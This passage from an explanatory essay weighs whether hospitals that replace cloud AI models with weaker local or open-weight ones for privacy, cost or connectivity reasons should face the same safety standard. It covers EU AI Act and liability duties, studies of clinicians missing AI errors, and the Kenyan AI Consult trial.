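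The hospital should also check any other software that uses the urgency rating. Schnurr describes a surgical risk score that sets the alarm thresholds of a second program on the ward. An update that improves the score can make those alarms less reliable, even if the second program hasn't changed. Schnurr considers it an open question who is responsible for such chains of software.

If the hospital makes the change now, the AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply, and until 2030 they will apply to the program only if its design changes significantly again after they take effect. If the hospital waits until they have taken effect, the same change makes all the duties apply immediately. The postponement therefore gives hospitals a reason to switch early, though they still have to comply with medical device law.

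The hospital must contact the body that certified the device and give doctors and nurses new instructions with the new accuracy figures. It also needs help from the program's maker. Under the European Union's amended rules, the maker, as the original provider, will have to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the hospital, as the new provider, technical access for testing.

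The hospital will also need a written agreement with the new model's supplier about the information and help the hospital requires. The amended Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source components from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A hospital that downloaded the weights may find it hard to get such an agreement from a foreign developer it has never dealt with.

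Patients will have a right to know that a high-risk AI system helps make decisions about them, but the Act doesn't require the hospital to tell them that it has replaced the model with a weaker one.

**Who is liable.** Suppose the local model rates a heart attack as a minor complaint and the patient is harmed as a result. Under the new directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market or into service counts as its manufacturer. The Commission's one-third limit on training compute doesn't help the hospital, because the guidelines that set it expressly exclude liability law.

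Under the previous directive, a public hospital could be liable as a manufacturer even if it didn't sell anything. The Court of Justice held this in 2001, in a case about a defective fluid that a Danish public hospital had prepared itself to flush a donor kidney. The court hasn't yet decided a similar case about software.

The program's maker remains liable for defects in the parts that the hospital didn't change. The model's developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component if it supplied the model commercially, but a volunteer who made the 4-bit copy and shared it for free is not liable. The patient can also sue the hospital for negligence under national law, for example if a doctor relied on the rating without examining the patient.

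The hospital could avoid most of these duties if the program's maker supplied a local version. The maker would then have to test that version, update the certificate and the instructions, and take responsibility for its defects as the manufacturer. The hospital would still have to use the program as instructed and supervise its staff.

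## Should the safety standard change with the constraint?

If a patient gets the wrong drug because a model invented a line in a summary, the harm is the same whether the hospital chose a small model to protect records or to save money. Under European law, the reason for choosing a model mostly makes no difference, but people disagree about whether it should. Some would hold every model used for the same purpose to the same standard. Others would allow a weaker model if the organisation adds safeguards, if the model is better than what people would otherwise have, or if the organisation can prove that it had no better option.

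### Four answers

One argument for a fixed standard is that an organisation's constraints don't make a model's errors less harmful. If a misplaced decimal point gives a child ten times the right dose, the child is in the same danger whether or not the clinic could afford a bigger server. Other safety rules work this way. A bus company that can only afford old buses must still have brakes that pass the same test as everyone else's. A clinic whose model fails the standard can still use it for less dangerous work, such as drafting appointment letters. The EU's AI Act comes close to this position for high-risk systems, because its accuracy duties depend on the system's purpose. A fixed standard also gives developers more reason to train small models to decline questions instead of making up answers.

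Supporters of extra safeguards reply that patients are affected by the whole process, not just the model. A weak model with a careful reviewer can be safer than a strong one that nobody checks. On this view, a hospital may choose its own model but has to add more protection if the model makes more errors. HARISSA, the system by Alkiek and colleagues that passes doubtful questions to a person, is based on similar reasoning.

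A third group compares the model with what people would use without it. A village health worker without a connection can't consult a frontier model, so a ban on phone-sized models may leave that worker with only memory and a paper manual. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* (2026), written mainly by researchers in China, argues that open-weight models widen access to care in poorer regions. Some companies that sell closed models block users in certain countries, whereas a clinic with a suitable machine can download an open-weight model, run it offline and adapt it to local cases. The article accepts that errors in medical advice could be fatal and holds whoever deploys the model responsible for the results.

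A hospital that bans all AI may also end up with something worse than no tool, because some staff may secretly paste patients' notes into personal chatbot accounts. An approved local model would keep the notes in the building and could log its output.

The remaining answer is to make organisations prove that the constraint leaves them no better option. An organisation that cites privacy may never have asked a provider for a suitable contract, and one that says it can't afford a better model may have preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Before being held to a lower safety standard, the organisation would have to show that it had considered a contracted cloud service, a confidential one and a larger local model, and explain why none would do. The EU already attaches a similar condition to its exemption for medical devices that hospitals make themselves.

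### The arithmetic of extra review

An invented example shows how much extra review a weaker model might need. A hospital produces 10,000 notes with a model, and each faulty note contains one error. The cloud model gets 2% of the notes wrong and the local model 5%. The number of errors that remain after review is:

errors left = notes × share with an error × (1 − share of errors that reviewers catch)

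| Invented figures | Errors before review | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Local model, same review | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| Local model, better review | 500 | 92% | 40 |
| Cloud model, if reviewers overlook more of its rarer errors | 200 | 50% | 100 |

The local model makes 2.5 times as many errors, so reviewers can miss only 8% of them, instead of 20%, for the same number to get through. The hospital could add a second reviewer, who would need to find 60 of the 100 errors that the first one missed. That is hard, because one careful reader has already overlooked these errors.

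A second review also takes time. *For the record*, a literature review on automated note-taking, reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that speed, a second review of 10,000 notes would add 750 hours.

But a more accurate model doesn't always leave fewer errors, as the last row of the table illustrates. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed more targets as the targets became rarer. In one version of the experiment, where 10% of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of checking can therefore rise when output is very accurate. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that employers have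 to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as an AI system becomes more accurate.

This effect would have to be very strong to cancel the cloud model's advantage. Reviewers would have to catch 80% of the errors when 5% of notes are wrong but only 50% when 2% are. The labelling experiment compared much larger differences in frequency, so it can't show whether that happens.

In the same experiment, pooling several people's judgments usually reduced misses, but not when each person missed more than half of the targets, because the majority was then usually wrong. A hospital with two or three reviewers should therefore recheck a note if any one of them objects.

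### How many errors reviewers catch

The assumed catch rate of 80% may be far too high. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty replies on average. A summary of the same study by epocrates says that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. If reviewers caught only a third of the errors in the invented example, about 133 of the cloud model's errors and 333 of the local model's would go uncaught.

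Wrong suggestions can also mislead doctors who would have been right on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows that expertise gives only partial protection, although the suggestions were wrong more often than any hospital would knowingly accept.

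Training, too, gives only partial protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on six written cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

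In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note, in their daily work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports that 11.5% of the 356 drafts that doctors assessed contained invented information, and 5.3% contained an error of any kind that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. Doctors left 14.9% of the 960 drafts with editing data unedited. If drafts with serious errors were as likely as any others to go unedited, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have entered the record with such an error. The true number could be lower, because doctors may be more likely to leave a draft unedited when it is correct.

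A pilot at NYU Langone Health suggests that fluent text makes this problem worse. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors edited less of the AI-written hospital summaries than of the doctor-written ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries.

Two results are much more encouraging. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), an AI system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings of lung tissue, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. The pathologist would probably have misread the tissue anyway in some of the other cases where the AI was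 wrong.

The difference may lie in what the reviewer has at hand to check the output against. A pathologist looks at the tissue itself, and a doctor who has just dictated a note remembers what it should say, but someone checking a reply to a patient's message may have to search the record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations from the software don't reliably help. *For the record* adds that missing information may be especially hard to spot. A hospital that relies on extra review should therefore prefer tasks whose source is short and in front of the reviewer.

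None of these experiments varied how many outputs a person had to check per hour, so they don't show whether the catch rate falls as workload rises. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that even motivated reviewers have limited capacity. A small experiment with AI agents, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), suggests that attention fades quickly even without a heavy workload. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect.

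Two systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Withholding doubtful answers can protect patients from some wrong advice, but it can also lead to missed treatment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 American clinicians made treatment decisions either with wrong AI predictions or with those predictions withheld. Withholding them restored much of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then failed to treat more of the patients who needed it. This happened only among clinicians new to AI, so some of these clinicians may have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

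A rule that requires more safeguards for models that make more errors also needs an agreed way of counting errors. *One note in three* (2026) checked 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of them, depending on the standard applied. Changing only the wording of the AI reviewers' instructions moved the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital could make a local model with a 5% error rate appear to have a 2% rate by defining errors more narrowly.

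### Rural hospitals and health workers without a connection

The organisations most likely to need a cheap model also find it hardest to provide extra review. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* reports that American clinics serving poorer patients often lack the support staff who would normally read incoming messages first. A rule requiring a second reviewer would in practice stop many of these clinics from using a weak model.

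For a rural hospital, however, the alternative to an AI draft is usually a doctor writing unaided, which can be better. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a large rural health system and compared AI-written replies with real ones. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may need longer to edit the AI's replies than to write their own. The hospital has no reason to accept a tool's errors if the tool doesn't save time.

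The best evidence on whether patients do better with an AI tool comes from a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse the officers' notes during each visit and displayed advice with a green, yellow or red signal.

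Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms and harm from a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but chance could explain this. The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits found that the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans improved with the tool, and an independent review found no serious harm linked to it. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

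A single success can give a more favourable impression. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. The trial doesn't show how common such cases are.

AI Consult checks clinicians' work rather than producing drafts for a person to review. When experts examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal, they rated 92% as safe and 4% as unsafe. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the experts considered 716 of their decisions to follow or reject it unjustified. The main problem therefore seems to have been that officers ignored sound advice. A weaker model may do less damage in this role than as an author, since the clinician makes a decision before the model comments. However, more false alarms would give officers another reason to ignore its advice.

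The trial tested AI Consult, which uses a cloud model rather than an offline one, in urban, private clinics that were regularly audited. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards of care might benefit more, but a weaker model would presumably help less, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Open-weight models do better in tests with written cases. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) had experts grade answers to 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. The five models tested included Google's MedGemma, which can run on modest hardware. All five scored at least 4.25 out of 5 for following medical guidelines, while Kenyan doctors scored 2.86.

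The doctors were at a disadvantage. Most had less than a year of experience, and they wrote by hand, with a median of 100 words per answer compared with 377 to 1,015 for the models. They also assumed the nurse they were advising already knew the basics. Mwaniki and colleagues did not measure hallucinations directly, and they warn against treating the scores as evidence that the models would do better with real patients.

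Language can matter more than model size. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected questions that Rwandan community health workers had recorded in their own language, Kinyarwanda. Meditron-70B, an open-weight medical model, averaged 3.99 out of 5 in English, compared with about 3.7 for local general practitioners, but its answers in Kinyarwanda were unusable. The other four models scored only 0.15 points lower there on average, but they were either cloud models or the full DeepSeek-R1, which is too large to run on a device a health worker could carry. A regulator who approved Meditron on its English score would have approved a tool that these health workers could not use in their own language.

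The Rwandan study also shows how requiring safeguards can reduce access. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, and each check cost a tenth of what the study paid its evaluators, checking all the answers would cost over $13 million a year. An answer from a model cost less than half a cent. A government that insisted on human review of every answer would probably offer no service.

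Wong Tien Yin and his co-authors, who warned about the rush to install DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals, see the lack of oversight as a reason for caution. Shen quotes their concern that underserved patients with complex needs "often lack the clinical oversight needed for safe implementation". The *Health Equity* article, though enthusiastic, also warns that hospitals with a 70-billion-parameter model could fall further behind those with the full 671 billion. Poorer patients would then permanently receive worse advice, and each improvement on "nothing" would make it easier to accept that gap. A permit that expires when a clinic gets a reliable connection would reduce this risk.

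The comparison with secret chatbot use has several weaknesses. A consumer chatbot often runs a stronger model than the hospital's own, so an approved local model may protect privacy better but make more errors. There is also little evidence on how common secret use is among clinicians. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German trainees in general practice, found that most participants had encountered hallucinations such as fabricated references, but it didn't establish whether they used chatbots against their employers' rules. And a hospital shouldn't get credit for being safer than misconduct that it could have prevented with a proper contract.

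### Proof, and what it costs

The Kenyan trial also supports those who want proof that the constraint is real. The clinics removed patients' identities before the model processed their notes, and the model cost four cents per patient, excluding the staff and software around it. A rich hospital with a good connection would find it hard to argue that it couldn't afford the same arrangement.

The main objection is Alkiek and colleagues' point about organisations without lawyers or an IT team. A small clinic like this may be unable to prove its constraint for the same reason it can't negotiate a contract. The burden of proof should therefore depend on the organisation's size. A university hospital could document the alternatives it had tested, while a village clinic could sign a short statement that it has no internet connection or that the regional health authority offers no shared service.

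Proof of need also doesn't make a model safe. A clinic at an Antarctic research station can easily show that it has no reliable connection, but a model that invents drug doses is just as dangerous there. Proof of need can justify considering a weaker model, but the clinic still has to show that the model does more good than harm.

### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

The claim that the injured person gains nothing from the constraint is true mainly when the constraint is cost. If a hospital uses a less reliable model to save money, the patient bears the extra risk and the hospital keeps the savings, unless it spends them on other patients. If the hospital does so to keep records in the building, the patient bears the risk but also benefits from the privacy. In a place without an internet connection, a health worker's patient gets help that would otherwise be unavailable. The case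 for a fixed standard is therefore strongest against a rich organisation that wants to save money.

A benefit to the patient justifies the risk only if the patient would accept the exchange. In the Kenyan trial, patients learned that clinicians might use AI and gave written consent. Patients outside trials often don't get that choice, and may never learn that their hospital has switched to a weaker model. In Kenya, where the access argument is strong, there was no device standard to relax, because the medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

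Consent works better when people can compare the options and choose between them, as a law firm's client can with a contracted cloud service and a local model that makes more mistakes. An unconscious patient can't do this, and someone with only one clinic within reach has little real choice. The user's consent also doesn't cover everyone a model writes about, such as Luigi Mangione, who never agreed to let iPhones summarise news about him.

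### Privacy and errors on one scale

Alkiek and colleagues weigh wrong answers, delays and deferrals in one formula, but treat privacy as a fixed limit. Their system may not send data to a cloud model, no matter how many errors that would prevent. This limit implies that a single disclosure is worse than any number of wrong answers. Hospitals routinely share records with outside laboratories and insurers, so few act on that belief.

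A hospital could compare the two harms by estimating how many people each would affect. In the invented example, using the cloud model leaves 60 fewer errors in 10,000 notes. If one in 20 of those errors would injure a patient, the cloud model prevents three injuries. If each note concerns a different person and the cloud model raises the chance of a leak of all 10,000 notes by one percentage point, the expected number of additional people exposed is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100. A hospital that rejects the cloud model on these figures is treating one injury as no worse than about 33 exposures.

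The calculation shows the hospital's priorities but hides some differences between the harms. A leak exposes everyone at once, whereas errors injure people one at a time. Exposure is trivial for some patients and dangerous for others, such as a woman hiding from a violent partner. Patients who fear exposure may also tell their doctors less, and the calculation would have to count the medical errors that result.

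People who regard confidentiality as a right object to trading it against safety at all. They argue that a hospital may not expose one patient to make another safer, just as it may not publish a patient's record because many readers would benefit. This objection is strong when a particular patient or client has refused to share their data, but weaker as a reason to deny cloud processing to everyone, including those who would prefer the more accurate model.

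### Evidence that would move each side

A trial of an offline model in rural clinics would give the most direct evidence on the disagreement about access. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to work with a phone-sized model, with a cloud model where a connection exists, or with neither, and count injuries as well as correct diagnoses. If a model that failed the usual standard still reduced injuries, defenders of a fixed standard would have to explain why those patients should go without it. An increase in injuries would support giving clinics no model. The trial would have to be large, since Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

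Supporters of extra safeguards need an experiment that varies both the error rate and the number of notes a reviewer checks per hour. Their position would be much stronger if reviewers caught 92% of a weak model's errors at a normal workload, and hard to defend if they caught only a third. A hospital can run a small version by planting known errors in test notes and counting how many its doctors find before any note enters a record.

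Those who demand proof could audit organisations that cite privacy or cost. Regulators would have good reason to ask for evidence first if most of these organisations could have obtained a suitable contract within a few months, but if most had tried and failed, requiring it would mainly delay help. A hospital could use anonymous surveys and network logs to find out how many staff already use personal chatbots, and so whether the alternative to a local model is no AI or unmonitored AI.
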